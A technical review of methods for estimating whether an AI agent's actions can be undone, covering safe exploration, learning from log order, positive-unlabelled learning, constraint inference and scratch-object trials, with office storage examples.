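δ-safety requires one return policy chosen without knowing which environment is true, whereas φ uses the best return policy for the true environment. Suppose a deleted file is in one of two archives, each equally likely, and a request to the wrong archive uses up the only attempt. The file is recoverable in either case, so φ is 1, but an agent that doesn't know which archive holds the file has only a 50 percent chance of recovering it, and an estimator meant for this agent should output that figure.

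Averaging the possible environments into one model is also a mistake. Suppose a restore command either always works or never works, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99.9 percent, when the true probability is still 50 percent. In Moldovan and Abbeel's experiments, a safety rule based on the averaged model did as badly as no safety rule.

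"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" proves that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The paper instead uses a stricter condition that is quick to compute but rejects some safe policies. It tests this approach on a simulated rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The table shows how much each version reduced its uncertainty about the height of the ground, measured as a fall in entropy.

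| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety rule learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. The others could recognise a crater without entering one because they could measure heights from a distance and already had a limit for how steep a slope they could climb. An office agent can likewise read a storage bucket's settings before deleting anything, but it needs a rule for telling from those settings whether the deleted data could be recovered.

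### Assuming that similar states are similarly safe

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, replace part of that rule with an assumption of smoothness. Each state s has an unknown safety value, which the agent can measure with some noise when it gets there. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of smooth functions, turns the measurements into a range of plausible values for each state. Let l(s′) be the lower end of the range at a state s′ already known to be safe, h the lowest acceptable value, and L the steepest slope at which safety can change. The agent classifies a state s as safe if

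l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two states.

Suppose the known state has a safety value of 1, the limit is 0 and the maximum slope is 0.25. At distance d the value can't be below 1 − 0.25d, so every state up to distance 4 is safe. If the agent then moves 3 units away and finds a value of at least 0.8 there, it can certify states up to 3.2 units further on, or 6.2 from the start in that direction, without having entered an unsafe state.

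A safe state can still be a dead end, so the agent also requires a path to the new state and a path back through states it has classified as safe. It can plan these paths because Turchetta and colleagues assume that it already knows where each action leads and has to learn only which states are safe. Under these assumptions, and starting from a set of states known to be safe, the algorithm explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, and with high probability never enters an unsafe state.

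The algorithm explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area of a simulated 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars in 525 rounds. The rover quickly got stuck when the algorithm didn't require a path back, and it drove over the edge of a crater when there was no safety limit. Turchetta and colleagues used less cautious settings than their theorem requires, so the result doesn't confirm the theorem's guarantee.

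They also say that safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge of the safety value, for example if that value can jump between neighbouring states.

### Why smoothness fails for the storage bucket

An office contains many such jumps. Suppose the agent wants to delete one file from a bucket with a simple delete command. Let the safety value be 1 if the file can be recovered and −1 if it can't, with the limit still at 0. The agent knows that the value is 1 for a bucket with versioning on. A second bucket has the same size, owner and contents, but versioning is off and no other copy of the file exists. If the difference in settings counts as a distance of 1, the rule gives 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75 and classifies the deletion as safe, although the true value is −1.

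The slope was too low, since the value falls by 2 over a distance of 1. With a maximum slope of 2, the agent can certify only buckets within a distance of 0.5 from the known one. This excludes the dangerous bucket, but also harmless ones that differ by more than 0.5 in size, even though size has nothing to do with recovery. The agent would be safe but learn almost nothing from one bucket about another.

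Counting a difference in versioning as a distance of 10 would work better, because the original slope then gives 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 and the agent holds back. But whoever chooses that distance must already know that versioning matters and size does not. If the bucket's description omits the versioning setting, the two buckets are at distance 0 and no slope can separate them.

Local generalization has the same weakness. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues discuss an X-ray where the risk of cancer might jump between a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm one. They reply that a better encoding would place the two far apart, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the encoding itself. But a general-purpose detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably treat two nearly identical bucket descriptions as close together. The right distance also depends on the action, since versioning matters for a simple delete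 but not for the "empty" function.

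## Does the order of events in ordinary logs show what cannot be undone?

A company that can't let an agent delete storage buckets for practice still has years of logs of what its staff and programs did. These logs show the order of events, which takes almost no effort to record. Grinsztajn and colleagues use the order of events to estimate reversibility without labels, rewards or deliberate attempts to undo anything.

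*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) explains the idea with a glass and a rubber ball falling off a table. The glass is always on the table first and in pieces on the floor afterwards. The ball bounces back up, so it is at table height both before and after it hits the floor. If two events always occur in the same order, the change from the first to the second is probably hard to undo.

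### From a log to a score

The program picks two observations from the same recorded trajectory, no more than w steps apart, and shuffles them. A neural network then predicts which one came first. The correct order is already in the recording, so nobody has to label anything.

The network has two identical branches, and each turns one observation into a list of numbers. Further layers combine the two lists into a single probability, ψ, that the first observation in the shuffled pair really came first. Training minimises

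loss = −y log ψ − (1 − y) log(1 − ψ)

where y is 1 if the pair is in its original order and 0 if the program swapped it. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which looks like a misprint.) If the network outputs 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a pair in the right order and 2.30 for a swapped pair. The loss is lowest when the output matches the frequencies in the data. If A came before B in 80 percent of the pairs, the best output is 0.8.

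ψ(s, s′) is therefore an estimate of precedence, with s as the earlier state. Suppose that action a in state s leads to state s′. Grinsztajn and colleagues define the action's *empirical reversibility* as

φ̄_π(s, a) = E_{s′} [ ψ_π(s′, s) ]

This is the probability that s′, the state after the action, comes before s, the state in which the agent took it, averaged over the possible outcomes. The subscript π indicates that the trajectories come from one behaviour policy. The glass scores 0 because the broken glass never comes first, and the ball scores 0.5 because the two orders are equally common. A score above 0.5 means that s′ usually comes before s in the log.

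An agent has to decide before it knows s′, so the program also trains a second network to predict the first network's score from the current observation and a proposed action. A gate could use this prediction to estimate whether the action is reversible.

### A penalty or a veto

The first use of the score is as a penalty during training. In Turf, a small grid world where walking on grass spoils it, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. It loses 0.1 × ψ for any step whose precedence ψ(s, s′) is above 0.8, so it loses 0.09 for a step with a precedence of 0.9. The agent can still take an irreversible step if the reward is large enough.

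This flexibility matters in Sokoban. Ferret estimates that about half of the levels require at least one irreversible push, for example because a box has to end up against a wall.

The second use is a veto. The program draws an action from the agent's policy. If the action's estimated reversibility is below a threshold β, the program discards it and draws again. Suppose the agent would choose three actions with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the first action's estimate is below the threshold. The agent then chooses the other two with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. If the estimates for all useful actions are below the threshold, the agent can't do its task. In Turf, this happened at thresholds above 0.4.

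### What a low score proves

Grinsztajn and colleagues prove two results about the score. Their Theorem 2 is

φ̄_π(s, a) ≥ φ_π(s, a) / 2

where φ_π is again the agent's own probability of return. Suppose 100 runs start in s and take action a, and 40 of them return to s and stop there. The log then contains 100 pairs with s first and 40 with s′ first. The score is 40/140, or 0.29, which is above the bound of 0.2.

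By the theorem, if an action scores 0.01, this agent returns to the earlier state at most 2 percent of the time. The score doesn't distinguish an action that no agent could undo from one that this agent never tries to undo.

Proposition 1 addresses this ambiguity by assuming that the agent sometimes acts at random. Let ρ be a probability such that the agent takes every action in every state at least that often. If K further steps can undo an action, the agent will stumble on those steps with a probability of at least ρ^K. Therefore

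φ̄_π(s, a) ≥ ρ^K / 2

and a score below this bound rules out a K-step undo. For an agent that chooses at random among four moves, ρ is 0.25 and the bound for a two-step undo is about 0.03. A modest amount of data could show that a score is lower than that.

An office agent has many more actions. Suppose it has 50 tools and picks one at random 10 percent of the time, so ρ = 0.1/50 = 0.002. For an undo that takes three tool calls, the bound is

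0.002³ / 2 = 4 × 10⁻⁹

To rule out a three-call undo, the score would have to be below four in a billion. A company would need about 750 million pairs, all in the same order, to establish this with 95 percent confidence, even if the pairs were independent. This calculation also understates the difficulty, because a restore command works only if the agent names the right file, and a random tool call would rarely do so. In most real logs some actions never occur, so ρ is 0 and the proposition's lower bound on the score is also 0.

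Both results also assume that the precedence values are exact and cover whole trajectories. In practice the network estimates them from pairs within the window w, so the first result can fail. Suppose an agent moves files to an archive, colleagues always ask for them back, and each file then spends two days in a state called "restore pending". With a one-day window, the log gives many pairs in which the file is in its folder first and in the archive second, but none in the opposite order, so archiving scores 0 even though every file comes back.

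### Why a high score proves nothing

Neither result prevents an irreversible action from getting a high score. Suppose every run starts in state s′, from which it reaches s with probability 0.1. In s, the agent has a 0.01 probability of taking an action that leads back to s′. Otherwise, the run ends. After taking that action, the agent has a 0.1 chance of returning to s, and no other policy could raise it.

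Out of 100,000 runs, about 10,000 go from s′ to s. About 100 of these go back to s′, and about 10 of those reach s again. Grinsztajn and colleagues show that precedence is the expected number of pairs in one order divided by the expected number in both orders. The action therefore scores about 10,000 / (10,000 + 100), or 0.99. Nine times out of ten the action is impossible to undo, but it scores almost twice as high as the ball.

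The exact score is 1 / (1 + 0.01). It doesn't depend on the chance of return, because that chance multiplies the number of pairs in both orders and cancels out. If the chance of return were one in a million, the score would still be 0.99. In this example the score depends only on how often the agent takes the action, and a rarer action looks more reversible.

A log of file names also makes deletion look reversible. People and agents create files far more often than they delete them, so the log often shows a file as absent and later as present, just as it would if a deleted file had been restored. The log doesn't distinguish between a report that nobody has written yet and one that somebody has deleted. The author can still write the first, but the only copy of the second may be gone.

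A perfect classifier with an infinite log would also give 0.99, so the number is not caused by a fault in the network or too little data.

### Where the training data came from

The method did well in Cartpole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the usual reward and left only the penalty for steps that looked hard to reverse. The agent still learned to balance the pole for 200 steps, the maximum. The estimator and the agent learned together, so the agent kept dropping the pole until both had improved.

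They then tested the veto in Cartpole+, a longer version that lasts up to 50,000 steps. With the veto set at 0.4, a policy that pushed the cart at random reached the maximum. Two standard learning agents, trained for 2 million steps without the veto, reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

The estimator had first trained on 100,000 trajectories from a random policy, averaging 20 steps each, or about 2 million steps in total. An episode ends early when the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track, and otherwise it lasts at least 200 steps. With an average of 20, at least 90,000 of the trajectories must have ended in failure.

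In Turf, an agent with the veto learned to reach its goal with an average of zero steps on the grass during training, over ten runs. That count excludes the earlier steps on the grass by the random policy that the estimator learned from.

In Sokoban, an agent with the penalty consistently solved all 1,000 levels in a set and learned faster than the same agent without it. The estimator had trained on 20 million pairs from 100,000 random trajectories. Ferret says only about 1 percent of Sokoban actions are irreversible. If random play has a similar rate and most episodes last the full 120 steps, those trajectories contained roughly 120,000 irreversible pushes.

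Ferret writes that the veto can guarantee safe and reversible behaviour from the first step in the environment. This is true only if steps are counted from the end of the estimator's training and the threshold is well chosen. Grinsztajn and colleagues show how much the threshold matters in another grid world, where an agent moves at random beside a cliff and wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The table shows how many of 250 steps the agent survived on average.

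| Chance of a push from the wind | No veto | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1 | 250.0 | 250.0 | 250.0 |
| 0.1 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 80.2 | 248.5 |
| 0.4 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 152.2 | 250.0 |

A threshold of 0.1 was enough to keep the agent from falling off the cliff when there was no wind, but with even a little wind, it fell off after 56 steps. An office would have to find the right threshold without being able to fail 5,000 times.

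These experiments show that a program can learn useful information about irreversibility from unlabelled failures. If a company's old logs already contain enough lost files and failed restores, nobody would need to cause new ones to use the method. But a log of careful work contains few failures, while a random policy in a simulator produces thousands.

### A number that rises with time

Precedence compares states in pairs. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, instead give each state s a single number, h(s), which they call the *h-potential*. It should be higher for states that tend to come later. Training maximises

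E[ h(s_{t+1}) − h(s_t) ] − λ E[ (h(s_{t+1}) − h(s_t))² ]

The first term is the average rise in h from one step to the next. The second penalises large changes in either direction, with weight λ. The change in h across a transition, η = h(s′) − h(s), then measures how irreversible the transition is.

Consider a log with only two states, "vase intact" and "vase broken". Let f be the share of recorded changes that go from intact to broken. The quantity to maximise is proportional to (2f − 1)η − λη², which is highest at

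η = (2f − 1) / (2λ)

With λ = 0.5, η is 1 if vases break and nobody repairs them, and 0 if repairs are as common as breakages.

Rahaman and colleagues trained h on 4,096 random runs through a grid full of vases. h stayed level as the agent walked around and jumped by about the same amount whenever a vase broke, so its total rise was roughly proportional to the number of broken vases. In Sokoban, h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall. When they penalized a goal-seeking agent for large rises in h, the agent broke fewer vases but also reached its goal less often.

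They point out that the behaviour policy can reverse the result. In a log from a workshop for kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, vases go from broken to intact, so h is lower for broken vases than for intact ones. If 80 percent of the recorded changes are repairs, f is 0.2 and η for breaking a vase is −0.6. The penalty applies only to rises in h, so the agent would not be penalised for breaking a vase.

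Rahaman and colleagues call such policies "demonic". Ideally, they would average over all possible policies, since very few would repair a vase. This is impossible in most environments, so they use a random policy, whose actions are too uncoordinated to repair anything.

No company could do the same with its live systems. Its logs come from skilled people, some of whom repair things as their job. In an IT desk's records, files mostly go from missing to restored. Ordinary logs of file creation also show files appearing more often than disappearing. With 10,000 creations and 100 deletions, f for deletion is about 0.01, and η is −0.98.

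The h-potential also requires a *dissipative* environment, roughly one that runs down over time, as a pendulum does when friction slows it. A billiard ball on a frictionless table is as likely to move from one position to another as to move back, so h is the same everywhere. Rahaman and colleagues confirmed this with a simulated car in a valley. With friction, h was highest where the car stood still at the bottom, but when they removed the friction, the differences in h were about ten times smaller and uninformative.

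An office can destroy things every day and still lack this drift. Rahaman and colleagues prove, for a simpler penalty on the size of h, that h(s) is proportional to the probability of being in s at the end of a run minus the probability of being there at the start. If these probabilities are equal for every state, h is 0 everywhere. Their equation for the penalty on changes gives the same result when the process starts in a steady state.

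This answer is correct if the log describes the state completely, because every state in a steady process eventually recurs. But suppose that a log records only the number of files in a folder, and that staff delete ten files a week and create ten others. The number is steady and h is flat, but the deleted files haven't come back. Rahaman and colleagues also warn that two states can have the same h when there is no path between them, so neither a flat h nor a high precedence score is a guarantee.

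h can also rise during changes that are easy to reverse. In another of their simulations, tomato plants lose 2 percent of their moisture at each step, and the agent can water them back to 100 percent. The potential h rose as the plants dried and fell when the agent watered one. Only a plant that has dried out completely is beyond saving, but h had been rising long before that.

### What goes wrong in a live log

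The most common error would probably be to treat actions that are never undone as actions that cannot be undone. Suppose an office agent renames files from "draft" to "final" 5,000 times and never renames one back. Precedence is 1, so renaming scores 0 and looks completely irreversible. The h-potential has the same problem, because f is 1. With the file counts used above, a gate based on precedence would block the agent from renaming a report but let it delete one.

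Grinsztajn and colleagues expect this problem. They assume that the agents producing the data are still learning, so their behaviour changes, and that something encourages them to vary their actions. A company's agent typically has a fixed model and a standard procedure, and there are good reasons not to vary them. Sorstkins and colleagues criticise precedence on the same grounds, noting that when a behaviour policy is nearly deterministic, the classifier can mislabel reversible actions as irreversible and irreversible actions as reversible. Their own running average of returns also depends on the behaviour policy.

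Timestamps, version numbers and serial numbers in log entries cause another problem because they only go up. A network that receives a timestamp can put any pair in order from that alone. Precedence is then 1 for every transition, so every action looks irreversible.

Rahaman and colleagues tested the effect of a clock by adding one to the vase world. The h-potential then rose by a roughly constant amount at every step, but most of the jumps from broken vases were still visible above that rise. The h-potential may therefore work better than precedence when there is a clock, because a program can subtract a steady rise. If the clock already leads a precedence network to give the correct order a probability of 1, a broken vase can't raise that probability.

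Timestamps are easy to remove, but many other things in an office also grow over time. Mailboxes fill up, customer lists get longer, and shared drives hold more files every month. A network trained on such logs would learn that more files means later. Deleting files makes the state resemble an earlier one, so in a growing organisation the network would be biased towards treating actions that destroy data as reversible. Removing every measure of size might correct this bias, but would also hide some real losses.

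Neither method can learn about effects that the log doesn't record. If staff often make a folder public for a few hours and then private again, "public" comes after "private" about as often as before it, so publishing scores about 0.5, the same as the rubber ball. The access setting is reversible, but a stranger may have copied the files while the folder was public. If the log records only the setting, more entries won't show whether that happened.

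Finally, some actions never appear in the log. Grinsztajn and colleagues define precedence only for pairs of states that occur in the same trajectory. If nobody has deleted a bucket, no trajectory contains states from both before and after a deletion. The network will still produce a number, based on what it learned from other actions, such as deleting single files. The log can't show whether this number is right because, as in the earlier example, two different worlds can produce identical data.

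Companies widen this gap when they restrict dangerous actions. If permissions or approval rules prevent agents from deleting storage buckets, the logs contain fewer examples of the actions that most need to be checked before they run.

### Evidence from other records

Some of the best evidence that order is useful in real records comes from medicine. Agrawal, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Time Irreversibility with Order-Contrastive Pre-training*, trained models to tell whether two radiology notes about the same patient were in the right order. They used about 158,000 pairs from a collection of notes on 82,839 cancer patients.

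The theory assumes that some features of a record are *time-irreversible*, meaning that once they appear, they never disappear. The word "metastasis" is close to being one, because it keeps appearing in later notes. The theory also assumes that while these features stay the same, all other features are equally likely to change in either direction. Given a further technical condition and enough pairs, the ordering task then picks out exactly the irreversible features.

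This assumption would fail in most offices, where habits such as renaming drafts produce changes that could be reversed but happen in only one direction. The ordering task would pick out these changes along with irreversible ones.

Agrawal and colleagues then used the selected words to recognise notes that reported a worsening cancer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a simple model restricted to those words scored 0.786 with labelled notes from only five patients, while one using all words scored 0.726. With all the labelled training patients, the scores were closer, at 0.864 and 0.856. Learning the order first was therefore most useful when labels were scarce, but a cancer specialist still had to provide some.

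Some of the selected words indicate that a note came later without describing anything irreversible. The list includes "new" and "increased", but also "decreased" and "stable". A radiologist can call a tumour stable only by comparing it with an earlier scan, so "stable" is a good sign of a later note.

For an office, this suggests using order to find promising features and then training the estimator on a few cases where people know whether an undo worked. Agrawal and colleagues also warn about shortcuts. Dates in the notes make the ordering task too easy. They are simple to remove, but other gradual changes across the records are harder to deal with. If the program compares consecutive notes with random pairs, it can also pick up events that recur at fixed intervals, such as a procedure that always takes place at the same time of day. Comparing correctly ordered pairs with swapped ones,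 as Grinsztajn and colleagues also do, avoids this.

Image research offers a way to look for features that change in one direction. *Made to Order* (2024) trains a network to sort shuffled images, and counts an exactly reversed order as correct because many changes could happen in either order. A similar network might find the counters in an office log so that a person could remove them, but it would also find steady, irreversible losses and couldn't distinguish them from the counters.

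Robotics researchers have used reversed recordings as plans. In *TRASS*, Nair, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2018) started with two blocks that fit together, pushed them apart at random, and trained a model on the recording played backwards. A real robot guided by the model fitted the blocks together again 75 percent of the time. The method requires that some set of actions can reverse every recorded change, so Nair and colleagues exclude tasks such as cracking an egg, mixing ingredients and welding. A reversed recording of a file deletion would show the file reappearing in its folder, but not whether any command could restore it.

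### Logs of software agents

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a precedence estimator or an h-potential on logs of software agents. The closest studies use other information. Zhai and colleagues classify an action's reversibility by the structure of its effect on the world. Waghmare and Sufi ran 2,158 recorded agent runs through a gate, but the gate used declared classes and did not estimate reversibility from the order of events.

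*GUI-Reflection* (2025) comes closer to learning from recordings. It takes screenshots from before and after single steps in existing datasets of app use, and trains a model to choose the action that would undo each step. The order of events only determines which screenshot is labeled "before" and which "after". The correct answers for the 8,642 training examples come from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which proposed an undo based on the screenshots.

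The runs that Waghmare and Sufi used would be poor data for learning precedence. They contain 12,076 proposed calls, an average of fewer than six per run, spread over 106 tools. An agent seldom has time in such a short run to take an action, discover that it was a mistake and reverse it. Months of logs from one workplace would contain more reversals, including some by people other than the agent, but they would also contain the habits and growing file counts that make the order of events misleading.

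## Can an estimator learn from successful undos and from failures that cost nothing?

Some log entries show a person undoing an action, such as taking a file out of the bin or changing a name back. Each is a positive example of reversibility that doesn't have to be inferred from the order of events. Logs rarely contain proof that an action was impossible to undo, because nobody tried to undo most actions.

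### Learning from the actions that people undid

*Positive-unlabelled learning* trains a classifier on data where only some of the positive examples are labelled. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives medical records as an example. A record lists a patient's diagnosed diseases, but a patient who hasn't been diagnosed with diabetes may still have the disease. Similarly, a file that kept its new name may have been easy to rename back.

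Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, start by training an ordinary classifier to predict which examples have a label. For an office log, it would predict which actions people undid. Let x describe an action and its situation. The log shows an action as undone only if it was reversible and somebody undid it, so

P(seen undone | x) = P(reversible | x) × P(undone | reversible, x)

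Suppose that the last factor is the same number, c, for every action. Then c is the share of reversible actions that people undo, and

P(reversible | x) = P(seen undone | x) / c

If the classifier's score is 0.06 and c is 0.1, the action has a 0.6 probability of being reversible. If c is 0.2, the probability is 0.3.

We can't tell from the log which value of c is right. Suppose 1,000 actions fit the same description and people undid 60 of them. Perhaps 600 were reversible and people undid one in ten of those, or perhaps 300 were reversible and people undid one in five. The log would be the same either way, but a gate with a threshold of 0.5 should allow the action in the first case and stop it in the second.

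The log does set a lower limit on c, because a score above c would give a probability above 1. If the highest score in the log is 0.08, c lies between 0.08 and 1, so an action with a score of 0.06 has a probability of being reversible between 0.06 and 0.75. The ranking of actions by score is correct whatever c is, so a company could use it to decide which actions to review first.

To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's scores over labelled examples held out of training. In a demonstration with artificial data, 20 such examples gave an estimate of 0.193 when the true value was 0.2. The calculation assumes that no negative example has the same description as a labelled one. An office log would often break this assumption by leaving out details such as a bucket's versioning setting.

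Suppose every action in a log has the same description, 60 percent of them are reversible, and people undo a tenth of those. Every score is then 0.06, so the estimate of c is also 0.06, and the formula gives 0.06 / 0.06 = 1. The estimator would rate every action as certainly reversible, although 40 percent are not.

Other ways of estimating c have a similar bias. According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), they all attribute as many missing labels as possible to a low c. This bias is dangerous for a gate because a lower c makes every action look more reversible.

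Bekker and Davis describe another approach that uses an *anchor set*, a group of cases all known to be positive. Renames could serve as one. If people reverse 2 percent of renames, c is 0.02 for renaming, but that value applies to other actions only if people undo those equally often.

### People undo their mistakes

Using a single c assumes that the undone actions are a random sample of the reversible ones. In an office they aren't, because people undo what they regret. They restore a file they need but don't undo a harmless rename. The table shows how this affects the estimates, using invented figures and a c of 0.3, the highest score in the log.

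| Action | Reversible cases | Share of those that people undo | Share seen undone | Estimated reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a file | 100% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Deleting a file | 60% | 50% | 30% | 100% |

The estimator now gets even the ranking wrong, rating deletion as completely safe and renaming as almost irreversible. More data of the same kind would only increase its confidence in this error.

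Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, deal with a similar bias in software agents. They try to find the safe runs among those a safety monitor flagged. Across four combinations of dataset and monitor, between 39.4 and 57.9 percent of alarms were on safe runs. Their known positives are safe runs that the monitor let through, which differ from the safe runs it flagged.

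The method adjusts the known examples to look more like flagged runs. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks safe runs first, was 0.644, compared with 0.47 to 0.59 for eight earlier methods. A random order would score about the share of safe runs, so the correction helped only modestly. But the method predicts safety, and nobody seems to have tried the same correction on undos.

The general remedy is to replace c with a *propensity*, e(x), the probability that people undo a reversible action with description x. Bekker and Davis note that a learner can correct the bias if we know how the labels came about, but otherwise needs further assumptions. An office could improve its records by logging every attempt to undo something, including failures, though people would still choose which undos to attempt.

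### Treating the unfamiliar as irreversible

A *one-class detector* avoids the problem of c by learning what one kind of example looks like and flagging anything different. If it learns from everything the office agent has done, it will flag the first deletion of a bucket. It will not flag an email, although sending one is irreversible, because the agent has sent thousands. Renaming is also familiar but can be reversed, so changing the detector's threshold cannot separate it from sending email.

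A detector trained only on actions that people undid would probably flag the emails. But it would also flag renaming if nobody ever changes a file name back. It would miss some deletions, because people often restore deleted files and a deletion with the bin switched off may look much like the others.

Bekker and Davis describe methods that combine this idea with an ordinary classifier. They first pick out unlabelled examples that look very different from the known positives, then train on these as negatives. In one version, the program hides some known positives among the unlabelled examples as "spies". Any unlabelled example that scores lower than every spy counts as negative. If the spies are restored files, renames that nobody reversed could easily score lower, and the classifier would learn that renaming is irreversible. These methods also need a smoothness assumption, which fails for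 storage buckets.

### Inferring rules from what experts avoid

Experts also provide evidence by avoiding actions. An expert who repeatedly takes a slow route when a faster one is available may know a reason not to take the faster one. *Constraint inference* is the attempt to recover such unstated prohibitions from recorded behaviour.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people usually choose trajectories with high rewards, and sometimes choose worse ones. If C is a set of forbidden actions, the probability of N recorded demonstrations is

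P(D | C) = [ e^{R(ξ₁)} × … × e^{R(ξ_N)} ] / Z(C)^N

where R(ξ) is the total reward of trajectory ξ, and Z(C) is the sum of e^{R(ξ)} over all the trajectories that C allows. Forbidding an attractive route that nobody took makes Z(C) smaller, which makes the recorded behaviour more probable. The program looks for the prohibition that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

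Suppose staff need to free up storage, and the model predicts that they would delete an old bucket 60 percent of the time and archive it 40 percent if both were allowed. In all 20 recorded cases, they archived it. If deletion were allowed, the chance of this would be 0.4²⁰, or about 1 in 91 million, so the program infers that deletion is forbidden.

The absence of an action from demonstrations is weak evidence that it is forbidden if the demonstrators would rarely have taken it anyway. If the model predicted a deletion in only one case in a thousand, there would be a 98 percent chance of seeing none in 20 cases even without a rule against it. In one of Scobee and Sastry's tests, an agent crossed a grid where one diagonal move was forbidden. The program failed to identify this rule because agents would hardly ever have made the move even if it were allowed. An office agent may consider destructive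 actions that no sensible employee would, and the demonstrations would not help it judge those.

The method also needs a limit on which prohibitions it considers. Without one, the best explanation is always that everything absent from the demonstrations is forbidden, which turns the method into a one-class detector. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one simple prohibition at a time and stop when the next would improve the fit too little. They tested this on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The program found the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three free squares as forbidden.

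To use the method, an office would need a model of what each action does, a numerical reward for each task, and demonstrations that never break the rule. Later methods relax some of these requirements:

- McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, allow for chance outcomes but still need to know the system's dynamics and the goal.
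- Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, do without a model of the environment. Their program learns a policy that generates possibly forbidden trajectories and treats those far from the demonstrations as negative examples.
- Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, balance caution against reward, but the learner must be able to observe the rewards.

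Yue, Li and Liu (2024) point out in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that existing algorithms in this line of work collect training samples from an interactive environment. In an office, that would mean carrying out the suspect plans or building a simulator.

One result seems to bring the method closer to irreversibility. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that constraint inference recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable, not only the failures themselves. If drivers avoid a tree, for example, the inferred constraint covers the tree and the positions and speeds from which a driver can no longer avoid hitting it. Demonstrations can't separate the two, because a driver who never hits the tree never enters those states either.

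The boundary depends on what the demonstrator can do. A car with better brakes can get closer to the tree. An administrator can leave a needed file in a Google Drive bin for 40 days and still restore it, but an agent that learned from the administrator and had only an ordinary user's rights would lose the file if it waited that long.

A more basic problem is that experts sometimes take irreversible actions on purpose. The inferred rule can't forbid anything the experts demonstrated, so if an administrator deletes one expired bucket, the program can no longer learn "never delete a bucket", even if the next bucket holds the only copy of its data. Scobee and Sastry leave to future work the case where people occasionally break a rule, but allowing exceptions would not help with email. Staff send emails every day because they want the client to read them, so their behaviour correctly shows that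 sending is acceptable but not that it is irreversible. Staff also avoid some reversible actions, such as renaming a shared folder, because they would annoy their colleagues.

### Trials on worthless objects

A company can test whether deleted data is recoverable, without risking anything valuable, by creating a storage bucket that holds only a worthless file. The agent deletes the bucket, waits as long as people usually take to notice a mistake, tries every documented way of undoing the deletion, and compares the result with a saved copy.

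For example, the agent puts a scratch file in a Google Drive bin. If Google's published deadlines are right, an attempt to restore the file on day 31 will fail for an ordinary user but succeed for an administrator, and by day 60 it will fail for both. The company then has one example of a successful restore by the administrator and one of a failed restore, each with a known delay, and has lost nothing of value. Waghmare and Sufi's undo tests on files and Git repositories used the same principle.

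A script can create a bucket for every combination of settings, so the company can test rare combinations without waiting for them to turn up. Five settings that can each be on or off give 32 combinations, and 32 trials are enough unless chance also affects the outcome, in which case each combination needs many trials. If an undo works in all of 300 independent trials, the company can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. Doing this for every combination takes 9,600 trials.

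All of these conclusions concern scratch objects. Applying them to real ones requires a *transfer assumption*:

P(reversible | a, z, scratch object) = P(reversible | a, z, real object)

Here a is the action and z is everything the company recorded about the situation, such as the provider, the tool, the settings, the actor's permissions and the delay. The equation holds if z includes everything that affects recovery. In the earlier example of two worlds that produce identical data, deleting a scratch bucket would reveal which world the agent is in, but only if real buckets behave like scratch ones.

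### Where scratch objects mislead

Size is an obvious difference. *Any backups with a data size greater than 400GB will fail*, a support notice from the backup software company Quest, describes a fault that no small trial would reveal. Restoring a 1 MB scratch file would work every time, but restoring a 500 GB backup would stop with an error.

A large restore can also finish too late to be useful. In Krebs on Security (2021), Fabian Wosar of the security company Emsisoft describes firms that had backups but had never tried a full restore. Some discovered that downloading a couple of petabytes would take three months. At that speed, about 2 gigabits per second, the scratch file would arrive in 4 milliseconds. A one-week time limit would therefore make only the real deletion irreversible.

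In *Getting Back Up*, Amvrosiadis and Bhadkamkar (2016) analysed 775 million jobs from more than 20,000 installations of backup software over three years. Misconfiguration caused most of the errors, and job size and backup policy complexity both helped predict them. An estimator should therefore receive both as inputs, and some of the trials should use large objects and complicated policies.

Trials also leave out other people. An agent that emails itself can delete the message from its own inbox, which makes sending email look reversible, but it can't delete a message from a real client's inbox. Nobody else edits a scratch document while the agent is restoring it, and probably nobody will claim the name of a deleted scratch bucket, but both could happen with real ones.

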